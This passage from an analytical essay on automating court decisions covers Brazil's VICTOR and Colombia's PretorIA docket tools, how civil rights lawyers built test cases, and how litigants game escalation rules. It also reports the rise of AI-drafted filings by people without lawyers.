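A court that decides 10,000 deposit claims a year by machine and reviews 2 percent of them, the rate the German states use, would read 200 files. If it found no missed claims, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 1.5 percent, or 150 claims a year. If the machine actually missed one claim a year, it would take 50 years, on average, for a missed claim to appear in the sample. Rhineland-Palatinate's 26,000 returns would give a much lower bound, about 1 in 8,700, but only because the state handles so many.

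These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every missed case. If she recognises only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3 / (n × s). With 300 files and a reviewer who spots one missed case in five, the bound rises from 1 percent to 5 percent. If her job is to check whether the machine applied current law correctly, s is close to zero for claims like the tenant's, and no sample is large enough.

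Random review is much better at finding common mistakes. If the machine misreads 3 percent of leases, a sample of 300 should contain about nine misread leases, and $18,000 is a reasonable price for discovering the problem.

To find bad precedents, the court could sample by rule instead of by claim. If deposit claims are decided under 200 legal rules, judges could read one claim per rule for $12,000, and the 1962 decision would be certain to come up. They would have to ask whether each rule still makes sense, and someone would have to keep a list of the rules the machine applies. But the cost would depend on the number of rules, no matter how few tenants complained about any one of them.

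## AI sorting of top-court dockets in Brazil and Colombia

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court keeps a numbered list of constitutional questions that recur in its appeals, and it has built software to match new appeals to that list. The list is close to what a court would need to sample claims by legal rule. Colombia's Constitutional Court instead uses software to label and search rulings, while people decide which cases matter. Judges still decide the cases in both courts, so neither tool is an automated adjudicator, but both show what can happen to an unusual case when software sorts it first.

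### General repercussion and numbered themes

A constitutional reform in 2004 gave the Brazilian court two ways to reduce repetitive litigation. One is the binding precedent, a short statement of law that lower courts and public authorities must follow. The other is a filter on extraordinary appeals, which bring constitutional questions to the court. Each must raise a question of general repercussion, one that matters beyond the parties for economic, political, social or legal reasons. The court can reject an appeal for failing this test only if two-thirds of the justices agree.

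When the court accepts a question, it assigns a theme number and picks a leading case. It can also suspend other cases in the country that raise the same question. Once it decides the leading case, lower courts apply the answer to the waiting cases. Theme 1404, for example, concerns whether prosecutors may use financial intelligence reports they obtained without a judge's permission. TJAM's *Boletim informativo*, a bulletin from the state court of Amazonas, lists it among the themes with a nationwide suspension.

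The numbering had reached at least 1403 by June 2025, according to TJSP's *Repercussão Geral* (2025), a list kept by São Paulo's state court. One question on the list is whether a professional footballer can claim damages because a sticker album used his picture.

Tinarrage, Ennes and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court*, mention a single 2014 ruling on public servants' pay that released 1,100 waiting cases for judgment in the lower courts. Matching a case to a theme can therefore determine both how long the case waits and how it ends.

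### How VICTOR reads an appeal

The court developed VICTOR with the University of Brasília. Maia Filho and Junquilho's *Projeto Victor* describes a plan to build machine-learning models that analyse incoming appeals by theme. The software extracts the text from each appeal's PDF files, identifies each document's type, and suggests a theme for staff to check. Silveira, Ribeiro and Freitas's *Uma análise da adequação normativa e constitucional do Projeto Victor* also describes it as support for sorting appeals. Coelho (2025), who wrote a dissertation on the system's transparency, says the court has implemented it.

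The early steps are difficult. *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court* (2018) describes files with no standard layout, poor scans, handwritten notes, stamps and stains. Some PDFs contain several documents and no index. Four specialist lawyers labelled 6,814 documents by hand as one of five types, such as "judgment" and "extraordinary appeal", or as "Others". The project used 70 percent for training, 20 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. The classifier was a Bi-LSTM, a neural network that reads a text forwards and backwards, keeping a running numerical summary of the text so far.

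"Others" was by far the largest class, with 280 documents. That is 41 percent of the paper's counts by class, which add up to 682, about a tenth of the collection. Errors at this stage carry over to the next. If the software mistakes an annex for the appeal itself, it will look for the theme in the wrong pages.

The program then has to match the appeal to a theme. *GLARE* (2024) is a study of special appeals, which go to the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional questions of federal law. The study collected 7,967 appeals and 190 themes. Matching them is difficult partly because the average appeal has 4,672 words and the average theme has 43, so the program has to find the equivalent of one long sentence in a much longer document. A program that ranks all 190 themes by similarity will also always put one first, even if none fits.

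### A new question and an old list

Suppose the deposit court has three themes: ordinary wear, late return of keys, and missing forwarding address. A tenant paid her deposit in a cryptocurrency that has since tripled in value, and she wants the coins back rather than their original price. No theme covers this. If the classifier's raw scores are 2, 0 and 0, it converts them into probabilities that must add up to one, about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The 0.79 means only that ordinary wear fits better than the other two themes.

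Adding a fourth answer, "other", helps if the classifier has learned to use it for files like this one. But the past files it learned "other" from include rare old questions and bad scans as well as new questions. An out-of-distribution score might also help, with the weaknesses already described. Wrongly labeling a file "other" is safer than wrongly matching it to a settled theme, provided that a person then reads the file, because a wrong match gives the claim the settled answer to a different question.

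If five appeals in 10,000 raise new questions and the classifier puts all five under old themes, its accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points, so a test of overall accuracy would hardly reveal these errors.

Tinarrage and colleagues came across this problem while trying to find every decision on the subject of five binding precedents, including decisions that predate them. They trained five models on 29,743 decisions that cited binding precedents, with the citations hidden, and then ran the models on 634,068 decisions in administrative and criminal law. Most of these decisions had nothing to do with the five precedents, and the models flagged far too many, so the researchers raised the thresholds, in most cases from 0.5 to above 0.99.

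That fixed only some of the models. For a precedent restricting the use of handcuffs, the study's LSTM model still flagged what works out to about 15,900 decisions, of which only 4.4 percent mentioned handcuffs. It had apparently learned to react to the Portuguese word for "use".

Another precedent gives defence lawyers access to evidence in criminal investigations. On 4 April 2017, one justice issued 255 similarly worded decisions on corruption investigations into politicians. The decisions were only marginally about access to evidence, but four of the five models flagged some of them, probably because of a copied passage about the rights of the defence.

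In the Brazilian state of Acre, a lower court gave temporary teachers the same 45 days of holiday as permanent ones, on grounds of equality. The state filed complaints with the Supreme Court, citing Binding Precedent 37, which forbids courts to raise public servants' pay on grounds of equality. The Supreme Court rejected the complaints because the dispute was about holidays, not pay. The study's best model for Precedent 37 matched these decisions to it. That was reasonable in a search for related decisions, but a router that applied the precedent to every match would have taken the 45 days away from the temporary teachers.

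The tenant who left no forwarding address has a different problem, because her claim does belong under the theme "missing forwarding address." Brazilian procedure lets a party argue that her case differs from a suspended theme and ask for the case to continue. That would help the cryptocurrency tenant if she noticed the mistake, but it wouldn't help the tenant whose case fits the theme. Staff reviewing a match would have to check whether a party is asking to change the answer, as well as whether the case fits the theme.

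### Later Brazilian tools

Da Silva and de Souza's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on the Brazilian Judiciary* discusses three more Supreme Court systems, including RAFA 2030, which labels cases by the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and MARIA, which uses generative AI to help draft texts such as case summaries. Neither of these two is designed to find new legal questions.

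VitórIA is more relevant because it groups similar cases for staff to handle together, which doesn't require a fixed list of themes. If fifty people appeal on a question that has no theme number yet, their cases could form a group, and staff could propose a new theme. However, a single appeal on a new question doesn't form a group.

### Whether settled questions stay settled

The argument for automating matched cases rests on the assumption that a question becomes routine once a top court has answered it. Tinarrage and colleagues expected to confirm this for binding precedents. If a precedent works, the number of similar cases at the Supreme Court should peak shortly before it is issued and then fall to a low, stable level. They looked for this pattern in decisions from 1989 to 2018 and did not find it for any of the five binding precedents they studied.

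| Binding precedent | What it settled | What followed at the Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (2008) | Police may use handcuffs only for stated reasons | Cases rose, but there were no similar earlier ones to compare |
| 14 (2009) | Defence lawyers may see documented evidence | Cases fell for a few years, then rose steeply |
| 17 (2009) | The state owes no late-payment interest during the normal period for paying court-ordered debts | Mixed: the main peak had already passed, and cases were rising again by 2018 |
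| 26 (2009) | Prisoners convicted of "heinous crimes" may move to a less strict regime | Cases rose from 2015, mostly from São Paulo |
| 37 (2014) | Courts may not raise public servants' pay on grounds of equality | New peaks in 2015, 2016 and 2017 |

The most common explanation is that a binding precedent gives losing parties a new way to reach the Supreme Court, by complaining that a lower court did not follow it. Many of these complaints failed on procedural grounds, but lawyers kept filing them.

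The wording of Precedent 26 also led to new disputes. The precedent lets a judge order a "criminological examination" of a prisoner, provided the judge gives reasons. São Paulo's public defenders had opposed these examinations from the start. The precedent settled the original question, but the later cases were largely about whether judges had given good enough reasons.

Some groups did not accept the answer. A 2003 law gave every federal public servant a raise of 59.87 reais. In about 30,000 cases over 15 years, litigants argued that the raise should have been a percentage of salary, and Precedent 37 did not stop them. Outside events also mattered. Congress amended the constitution a month after Precedent 17, which left judges unsure whether the precedent still applied. The corruption investigations brought more disputes over access to evidence.

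A large caveat to these results is that the researchers chose the five precedents partly because courts cite them often, which favours precedents that failed to end disputes. Brazil had 58 binding precedents, and some of the other 53 may have worked well and so been cited rarely. The data also cover only the Supreme Court, as Tinarrage and colleagues acknowledge, so they can't show whether litigation fell in the lower courts. Numbered themes might also work differently from binding precedents.

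Still, five examples are enough to show that a case can match a settled question without being routine. A router that treated every such match as routine would have left the São Paulo complaints to a machine, although the dispute over what counts as a good reason was new.

### How Colombia selects tutelas

A tutela is a fast-track claim to protect a fundamental right. Anyone can file one, and a judge must rule within ten days. Every ruling then goes to the Constitutional Court, which picks a few for review and uses them to develop the law on fundamental rights.

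*PretorIA y la automatización del procesamiento de causas de derechos humanos* (Saavedra and Upegui, 2021) reports that the court received 620,242 files in 2019 and issued 404 rulings on tutelas it had selected. That is one ruling for every 1,535 files, although some rulings decide several cases at once. The load has probably grown since. *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (Universidad del Rosario, 2026) cites a newspaper story whose headline gives a figure of 5,000 tutelas a day. If that means working days, it is about twice the 2019 rate.

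Each month the court draws two of its magistrates by lot to select cases. In 2019 they would have faced about 51,700 files a month, which would have taken 860 hours at one minute each, so the magistrates see only a shortlist. Law students supervised by court staff write short structured summaries, and the staff and the two magistrates preselect cases.

Any citizen can ask the magistrates to consider a case, even if it is not on the shortlist. If they turn a case down, another magistrate or one of three public bodies, including the ombudsman, has 15 days to insist that they look again. As with the free-text field on a German tax return, a person can start either process regardless of what the software has found.

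The magistrates have wide discretion and don't have to explain each choice, but since 2015 they have had to name the criteria they used. This reform followed a scandal in which a magistrate allegedly took bribes to influence selection. The listed criteria include the novelty of the matter, the need to clarify a right, a possible breach of the court's own precedent, and the urgency of protecting someone. A case with familiar facts can meet any of the last three.

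### What PretorIA does and leaves out

PretorIA grew out of Prometea, a system used by prosecutors in Buenos Aires. Prometea compares a new case with earlier ones, finds the solution that prosecutors proposed in those, and drafts an opinion proposing it again, which is nearly the opposite of detecting novelty.

Prometea's developers ran a trial at the Colombian court between November 2018 and January 2019. They reported that the program had analysed 2,016 rulings in two minutes and suggested the 32 most urgent. This result shows that the program is fast, but not whether the magistrates would have picked the same 32 or what was in the other 1,984.

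For PretorIA, the same team and the court dropped prediction. The version that Saavedra and Upegui describe, from just before its planned launch in 2021, did not use machine learning either. Court staff defined categories, starting with the right to health, and programmers wrote rules to detect them from keywords, sentence patterns and combinations of the two. To give an invented example, a rule might apply the label "transport" when a ruling mentions travel costs near a medical appointment. Staff can search by label or word, read a sheet listing the labels found in a ruling, and view statistics on the whole docket. The program doesn't recommend which cases to select.

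This design avoids the worst result of a fixed list, which is giving an old answer to a tutela that raises a new question. Such a tutela may still get no label or a misleading one. The risk is that students who start by searching for labels they know will read unlabeled files last or not at all. The court could use the missing labels to find unfamiliar cases by searching for health rulings with few or no labels, a test that would be crude but easy to run.

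PretorIA also reads the lower judge's ruling. If the judge left out a claimant's unusual argument, no rule can detect it in that text.

The court planned to check the labels regularly against rulings that staff had labelled by hand, for example in a batch of 2,500. Saavedra and Upegui also suggest measuring whether staff work faster. Both checks are sensible, but neither would count the important tutelas that nobody selected. A random sample of rejected files could be used to estimate that number, but if missed cases were as common as the court's 404 rulings, a sample of 3,000 files would contain only about two.

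### Ruling T-323

In 2024 the Corte Constitucional used a selected tutela to address AI in judging. A mother had sued her autistic son's health insurer over the fees it charged for his care, and a judge in Cartagena asked ChatGPT questions while writing his ruling. In Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the court told the insurer to stop charging the fees and to pay for the boy's travel to appointments. It also treated the judiciary's use of AI as a matter of due process, set guidelines for it, and urged judges and court staff to follow them.

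PretorIA's design fits such limits because people select the cases. But its labels would probably have missed what was new in this one. Disputes over health care are among the most common tutelas, and a set of health categories would likely have marked the case as a familiar argument about fees, while the new question came from how the judge had written his ruling. The court had little need for software to find the case, because newspapers around the world had reported on the judge's use of ChatGPT in early 2023.

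## How advocates build a new legal question from ordinary facts

Many landmark cases have ordinary facts because the new legal question came from the lawyers. Suppose a tenants' group wants to overturn the 1962 rule on forwarding addresses. Its lawyers would search hundreds of lost claims for a tenant whose landlord plainly knew how to reach her. They would file in a court whose decisions can be appealed up to the supreme court, and ask for both the $1,400 and a declaration that the rule is no longer law. They might call an expert on how landlords contact former tenants, and ask other groups to file supporting briefs. The surface facts would match those of many earlier claims, but nearly everything the lawyers added would be in the court file, where a program could read it.

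### From equal schools to integrated schools

The NAACP's campaign against school segregation took more than twenty years. According to the Thurgood Marshall Institute's *A Call to Secure Equal Educational Opportunities for All*, the organisation hired the lawyer Nathan Margold in 1930, and his 218-page report set out a legal strategy. *Garland's Million* recounts that the foundation grant behind the campaign came to barely $30,000 after the Wall Street crash.

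Margold advised against attacking all school segregation at once. *NAACP v. Jim Crow*, a history published by the American Federation of Teachers, explains that he wanted to challenge southern school systems as states actually ran them, with far less money for Black schools. A state would then have to pay for equal schools or admit everyone to the same ones. The lawyers hoped that early wins would make *Plessy* easier to challenge later. But no court file contained this plan, and a program would have classified a suit for equal facilities as a request to apply *Plessy*.

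Charles Hamilton Houston, who took over in 1933, added suits against graduate and professional schools. Several southern states had no law school for Black students, so they couldn't argue that their separate schools were roughly equal. Houston's team also chose plaintiffs carefully. One of them, Donald Murray, was an Amherst College graduate with a rejection letter from the University of Maryland's law school that gave his race as the reason. Maryland's courts ordered the school to admit him.

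*Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938) took a similar argument to the US Supreme Court. Missouri had offered to pay Lloyd Gaines's fees at a law school in another state. The Court held that if Missouri taught law to white residents within the state, it had to do the same for Black residents. A program might have flagged the remedy, since Gaines wanted a place at a white university. But his legal theory fitted within *Plessy*, and Missouri responded by opening a separate law school. A better clue was that the same few lawyers kept bringing similar suits in different states. A program that linked filings by lawyer could have detected a campaign before any single complaint looked unusual.

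When Heman Sweatt sued for admission to the University of Texas law school in 1946, the state opened a separate law school for Black students, at first in two rented rooms with no library. Houston's successor, Thurgood Marshall, could have won by comparing the libraries, but he also called Robert Redfield, an anthropologist with a law degree, who testified that segregation itself harmed education by increasing distrust between the groups. The Texas courts ruled against Sweatt, but the testimony stayed in the record. In the US Supreme Court, the NAACP argued that *Plessy* should be overruled, and the federal government filed a brief supporting Sweatt. Redfield's testimony and the government's brief were strong signals of a new legal question, but a router at intake could not have used them because the testimony came at trial and the brief came at the last stage.

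George McLaurin challenged segregation without claiming that his facilities were unequal. After he first sued, the University of Oklahoma admitted him as a graduate student but made him sit apart from his classmates. He had the same teachers as they did, so when he went back to court, his complaint was about the separation itself. If a program had checked every segregation complaint for a claim of unequal facilities, his would have stood out because it lacked one.

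Sweatt and McLaurin won on the same day in June 1950, but the Supreme Court left *Plessy* in place. Marshall then met with 43 other lawyers and 14 NAACP branch presidents. They resolved to attack segregation directly in every future education case and to accept no remedy other than ending it. This changed the request for relief, which is probably the easiest part of a complaint for software to read.

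The lawyers could still argue in the alternative that the schools were unequal. The South Carolina complaint alleged unequal facilities but asked the court to forbid any distinction by race, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Briggs v. Elliott* (1952). The justices sent the case back so that the trial court could consider the school board's report on its progress towards equal schools. Two justices dissented, calling the report "wholly irrelevant to the constitutional question", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Briggs v. Elliott*.

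For the school cases, the NAACP also prepared evidence that segregation harmed children however good their school buildings were. The psychologists Kenneth and Mamie Clark had shown Black children aged three to seven two brown dolls and two white ones, and asked them to pick, for example, the nice doll or the one that looked bad. Most of the children preferred the white dolls, which the Clarks interpreted as self-rejection. This was weak evidence about schools, because Black children in mixed northern schools had preferred the white dolls too. But a detector of unusual filings could have flagged the case without judging the research, because it was unusual to have a psychologist on the witness list in a dispute over schools.

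### *Plessy*, *Lawrence* and *Heller*

*Plessy* was a carefully built test case. In 1891 New Orleans residents formed a committee to challenge Louisiana's law on separate railway coaches. Their first volunteer had a ticket to another state, and the case ended when Louisiana's highest court held that the law didn't cover journeys between states. The committee then chose Homer Plessy, who could pass for white, for a journey within Louisiana. It told the railway in advance and hired a private detective to arrest him.

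Plessy's lawyers argued that separation marked Black passengers as inferior. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to one, giving segregation a national precedent that lasted 58 years. A detector of deliberately constructed challenges would have been right to flag the case for human review, but human review made the law worse for the people who had sought that review. In 1950, Marshall likewise worried that losing the school cases would set a devastating precedent.

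*Lawrence v. Texas* began by chance in 1998, when sheriff's deputies answering a false report about an armed man entered John Lawrence's flat. They arrested him and Tyron Garner for having sex, which was a crime in Texas for two men. Lawyers from Lambda Legal, a gay rights organisation, took the case. The men pleaded no contest, which kept the facts out of dispute. When their lawyers realised that the $100 fine was too small to allow an appeal, they asked the judge to raise it, and he made it $125. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down the law and overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986).

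An automated adjudicator given only the arrest report would have classified the case as a petty offence and issued a fine. The lawyers' filings, which argued that the statute was unconstitutional, were a much better clue that the case was novel. So was the request for a larger fine, which few defendants make.

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the lawyers began with the legal question and then looked for plaintiffs. They wanted the Supreme Court to hold that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to own a gun. They sued in Washington because it banned nearly all handguns and is not a state, so they could avoid arguing about whether the amendment binds states. They chose three men and three women of different ages, races and occupations as plaintiffs. An appeals court dismissed five of the six because they had only said they wanted guns. It let Dick Heller, a security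 guard, continue because he had applied to register a handgun and been refused. He won in the Supreme Court by five votes to four.

*Heller* would have been easy to detect as novel from the complaint, because the six plaintiffs had no incident in common and asked for a court order but no damages. That combination is unusual in an ordinary dispute.

### Supporting briefs and the choice of cases

Human judges already use some of these signals. The US Supreme Court chooses nearly all its cases from petitions, and four of the nine justices must vote to hear one. Caldeira and Wright (1988), in *Organized Interests and Agenda Setting in the Supreme Court*, tested whether amicus briefs from outside groups affect that choice. They argued that a brief shows the justices how much a case matters beyond its parties. Their data cover 1,906 petitions from the 1982 term whose filers had paid the court fee:

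| | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one brief | 54 | 94 | 36% |
| No brief | 91 | 1,667 | 5% |

The presence of a brief identified the cases the Court chose with a specificity of about 95 percent but a sensitivity of only 37 percent. Even briefs against review raised the chance of a grant. Caldeira and Wright concluded that the existence of a brief matters more than its argument.

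Groups may file briefs in cases the Court would have taken anyway. Frost's *Academic round-up* describes a follow-up in which Caldeira and Wright added the 1968 and 1990 terms and controlled for many more features of each case. Briefs remained one of the three best predictors, along with participation by the federal government and conflict among lower courts. These controls weaken the objection but can't rule it out. *The Power Players Behind Supreme Court Petitions* (Feldman, 2025) reports that a later paper by Caldeira, Wright and Zorn found that the influence of briefs "has steadily declined" as their number grew.

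Lane, Schoenherr and colleagues, in *Judicial Discretion and U.S. Supreme Court Agenda Setting*, studied 360 petitions from the 1986 to 1993 terms that the justices had already shortlisted for discussion. They estimated a 32 percent chance that the Court would grant a petition with no brief, 36 percent with one supporting brief and 55 percent with five. The estimate for one opposing brief was 46 percent, but its margin of error ran from 31 to 61 percent, so the study can't show that opposing briefs matter more than supporting ones. A clear conflict among lower courts raised the chance to 69 percent. This suggests that a router should look first for disagreement among judges and second for outside interest.

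Outside groups still file briefs at this stage for only a small share of petitions, but such briefs are common in the cases the Court goes on to hear. In the 2014 term, they filed them in 177 cases, while the Court disposed of 7,006, according to Empirical SCOTUS (2016). Of the cases argued that term, 44 percent had at least one, and by the 2024 term the share was 68 percent, according to a National Law Journal count cited in *Want cert?* (2025).

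The choice of lawyer may also be a signal. Feldman analysed more than 12,300 paid petitions from 2017 to 2024 in *Why the Supreme Court agrees to hear some cases and not others*. Petitions were more likely to be granted when either side hired a Supreme Court specialist, and the difference was larger when the specialist opposed the petition. Hiring an expensive lawyer to oppose a petition may indicate that the stakes are high, though Feldman cautions that his data don't prove causation.

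All these studies predict which cases the Court will hear. Many of those cases only resolve a disagreement among lower courts, so a method that predicts selection well could be poor at predicting changes in doctrine.

### A detector that reads arguments and remedies

A detector can work without using a case's surface facts. SCOTUSblog's *What cases might the court grant next?* ranks pending petitions with a formula that gives the most weight to how often the justices have postponed a decision on each one. The formula also includes conflicts and dissents in the lower courts, involvement by the federal government's lawyers, supporting briefs and the quality of counsel.

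A trial court would have fewer clues, because dissents and postponed votes come later. It could still check whether a party asks it to abandon a precedent, seeks money and also an order against a rule, or has lawyers who are bringing similar suits elsewhere. These checks would probably have flagged the Topeka complaint and *Heller*. They would have been less reliable on *Gaines*, where the lawyers were still arguing within the old rule.

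A detector of novel cases would depend heavily on how complaints are drafted. In 1955 a federal judge named Hayes refused to convene a three-judge court in a dispute over separate schools, because the complaint didn't show that the defendants were state officers enforcing state law. The plaintiffs then amended the complaint. The schools hadn't changed, but the first complaint had lacked the wording needed to trigger the three-judge rule. A person without a lawyer may never learn what wording their complaint lacks.

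Clarence Gideon petitioned the Supreme Court from prison without a lawyer, and he didn't ask it to overrule any precedent. Twenty-two states supported him in a brief, but only after the Court had taken his case and appointed him a lawyer. A detector that relied on briefs or counsel would have scored his petition near the bottom.

Poor petitioners still rarely have such support. In the 2025 article, Feldman found that only 25 of the 3,785 petitions the Court had decided without charging a fee had an amicus brief. A March 2026 copy of SCOTUSgate, an unofficial dashboard, lists grant rates of 4.4 percent for paid petitions and 0.3 percent for unpaid ones. Some of that gap reflects weaker petitions, since many unpaid ones raise frivolous issues or depend on their particular facts. The figures can't show how many unpaid petitions raise good legal questions.

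Litigants with money can also buy the signals. Lazarus, a Harvard law professor, found that the Court grants petitions at a significantly higher rate when they are filed by lawyers who specialize in practicing before it, and that those lawyers mainly represent businesses. *The Amicus Machine* describes how leading lawyers recruit others to file supporting briefs. A landlords' association could therefore get a human judge to hear its challenge to a tenant protection law much more easily than a tenant could get one to hear her own challenge.

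Even a campaign on behalf of poor people doesn't represent the views of all of them. *The Debate over Strategies* (Oxford University Press) recounts that W. E. B. Du Bois, a founding member of the NAACP, vigorously opposed its litigation plan. A router that relied on campaigns would send judges the questions the campaigners had picked.

The court could reduce the gap by flagging the rule instead of individual claims. Once a tenants' group challenged the 1962 rule, the system could hold every claim under that rule, including claims from tenants who wrote only that they wanted their money back. Brazil's Supreme Court does roughly this when it suspends cases that share a theme. Flagging the rule would help unrepresented tenants only if somebody else had already challenged the rule that applied to them.

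### Test cases before a machine

Lawyers bring test cases to judges who can't change the law. The judges in *Briggs* later wrote that they had followed *Plessy* and *Gong Lum* as they understood them (*Briggs v. Elliott*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of South Carolina, 1955). The NAACP needed a trial to provide evidence on the record and a right of appeal. Redfield's testimony reached the Supreme Court even though the trial judge ruled against Sweatt. If an automated adjudicator accepted no expert witnesses and made no findings about their testimony, the higher court would have much less to review.

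A machine that rejected campaigners' claims quickly could help them by letting them appeal sooner. Sweatt applied to law school in 1946 and won in the Supreme Court in 1950. If the first decision had taken an hour instead of requiring a trial, his lawyers might have reached the Supreme Court earlier, provided that a human court had heard their witnesses along the way. A quick rejection would not help campaigners where a losing claimant cannot appeal, as with a small-claims plaintiff in California. Campaigners would have to file in another court, leaving the machine with the claims of people who had no lawyer to choose a court for them.

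Cost can also deter a challenge. Suppose challenging the 1962 rule costs $50,000 and has a 5 percent chance of success. The tenant's own expected gain is $70, so no sensible client would pay for it. A group that counted the benefit to all tenants might pay, but only if the case could move from the automated adjudicator to a court that can overrule the 1962 decision.

The plaintiffs also need a reason to take part. Those in *Briggs* lost jobs, homes and even lives over the following five years, according to DocsTeach's *Dissenting Opinion Briggs v. Elliott*. A tenant risks far less, perhaps a bad reference, but she too would want some prospect of changing the rule. If no claim could get past the automated adjudicator, a tenants' group would do better to lobby the legislature, and the court's files would show no challenges to the rule.

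## Litigants who seek or avoid the human judge

A tenants' group that brings a test case wants a judge who can help change the law. Other litigants may want a judge because they expect to win more often or to pay later, and some prefer a machine because they can predict its decisions. Litigants who learn what triggers escalation to a judge can draft their papers to cause or avoid it.

### How people respond to a classifier

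Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with an example from school admissions. Pupils from homes with more books do better at school, so a program might use the number of books to select pupils. Parents who find out can fill the attic with cheap books that nobody reads.

The paper models this as a game in which a "Jury" first publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects people. A "Contestant" may then change the classifier's input, but only does so if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. The Jury can allow for this by raising its threshold. Suppose a school accepts children from homes with at least 50 books, and parents can afford to buy 50 more. The school can raise the requirement to 100, but a family that owns 60 books and reads them then has to buy another 40.

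Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal classifier when each state has its own price, as with books. With more complicated costs, the problem is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it remains intractable even if the classifier only has to be locally optimal. A court can work with a rule that isn't the best possible, but it has to know what triggering the rule costs a litigant.

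### When it pays to claim novelty

Suppose the deposit court sends a claim to a judge whenever a party says it raises a new legal question. Let p_H be that party's chance of winning before a human, p_M the chance before the machine, S the stake and c the cost of making the claim. Claiming novelty pays if:

(p_H − p_M) × S > c

Some parties also gain from delay. If the delay is worth D, the condition becomes:

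(p_H − p_M) × S + D > c

Here are three invented litigants, each with $1,400 at stake and a three-month wait for a judge:

| Litigant | Chance with machine | Chance with judge | Value of better chance | Value of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant with no forwarding address, whose landlord had her phone number | 1% | 11% | $140 | $0 |
| Tenant who damaged the walls and has no new argument | 6% | 8% | $28 | $0 |
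| Landlord who owes the deposit and borrows at 10 percent a year | 6% | 6% | $0 | $35 |

If writing the claim with a chatbot takes $5 worth of a litigant's time, all three litigants will make it, although only the first has a question that a human judge should decide.

False claims slow down the true ones. Suppose one judge can review 20 claims a week. If claims arrive at random and review times vary randomly, a standard queueing formula gives:

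average weeks from filing to decision = 1 / (reviews per week − claims per week)

With 10 genuine claims a week, a claim takes half a working day on average. Adding nine false claims a week raises the average to a full week. With 15 false claims, the judge receives 25 claims a week and the queue grows by five a week. After a year, 260 claims are waiting and a new one takes 13 weeks, which is the delay in the table. After two years, a new claim takes six months and the delay is worth $70 to the landlord, so a long queue attracts more litigants who want a delay.

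Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) reach a more hopeful result about abstention in *When In Doubt, Abstain*. In their example, a program scores people from −2 to 2 and should accept those above zero, but it abstains on scores near zero. Abstention gives an applicant nothing, so an unqualified applicant has to fake a much higher score to benefit. If applicants will move their scores by at most one point, and an abstention counts for a fifth as much loss as an error, the best abstention rule cuts the program's average loss from 0.25 to 0.05.

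In court, however, abstention sends the case to a judge, which may be what the litigant wants. In this example, the cost of faking is the square of the distance the score moves. A litigant with a true score of −1.5 could reach the abstention zone, which starts at −1, at a cost of about a quarter of the value of winning. Faking would be worthwhile if a judge would rule for her more than a quarter of the time. Abstention would then encourage the manipulation it deters in the paper.

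### Drafting for a procedural track

American plaintiffs have long drafted claims to choose their court. Federal courts hear ordinary disputes between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. In *St. Paul Mercury v. Red Cab* (1938), the Supreme Court said that a plaintiff who prefers a state court may sue for less than the federal minimum. The Court limited this option in *Standard Fire v. Knowles* (2013), holding that the lead plaintiff in a class action couldn't keep the case in state court by promising that the whole class would seek less than $5 million.

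In a recent example, online guides sent people with AI-drafted immigration petitions to the federal court in Vermont because of its reputation for speed, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. Filings there rose from about 45 to more than 1,100 a year. Shah and Levy (2026) also call this forum shopping in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*.

### Machine-drafted filings

Language models have made it much easier to write a legal claim. Shah and Levy found that people without lawyers were involved in about 11 percent of non-prisoner federal civil cases for two decades, and in 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. They also ran an AI-text detector on random samples of complaints, which flagged one of 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of 2026 civil suits in two California counties, excluding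 debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

Nobody has shown that AI caused the rise in filings. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts makes this point in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, noting that filings by self-represented litigants also rose nearly 13 percent from 2007 to 2013, a period that included the Great Recession. The recent increase is much larger. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found that self-representation rose most in suits that require a lot of drafting, and fell in social security appeals, where capped fees make representatives affordable. That pattern is consistent with drafting having become easier, but doesn't prove it.

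Complaints that seem to be drafted with AI look more professional but do no better in court. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared self-represented complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with others from the same period. The flagged complaints cited more authorities, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest, and they won no more often. A router that treats citations and a developed legal theory as signs of a serious challenge will therefore become less reliable. It might even score invented precedents as novel, since no earlier file contains them. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) cites lawyers for mortgage companies who report many suits with fabricated citations and debunked arguments.

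Easier drafting also has a benefit. A tenant who would once have written only that she wanted her money back can now explain why the 1962 rule makes no sense when her landlord has her phone number.

Even a hopeless case can take up a lot of staff time. Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* describes a Minnesota man whose handwritten complaint failed within a month. He returned with a typed complaint, written with the help of chatbots, and 50 more filings. Staff had to read and record every filing before the judge dismissed the case. Shah and Levy suggest that the pressure on courts may eventually require a new lower court that handles the simplest cases mostly with AI. Litigants sent there could use the same chatbots to argue that their cases belong in another court.

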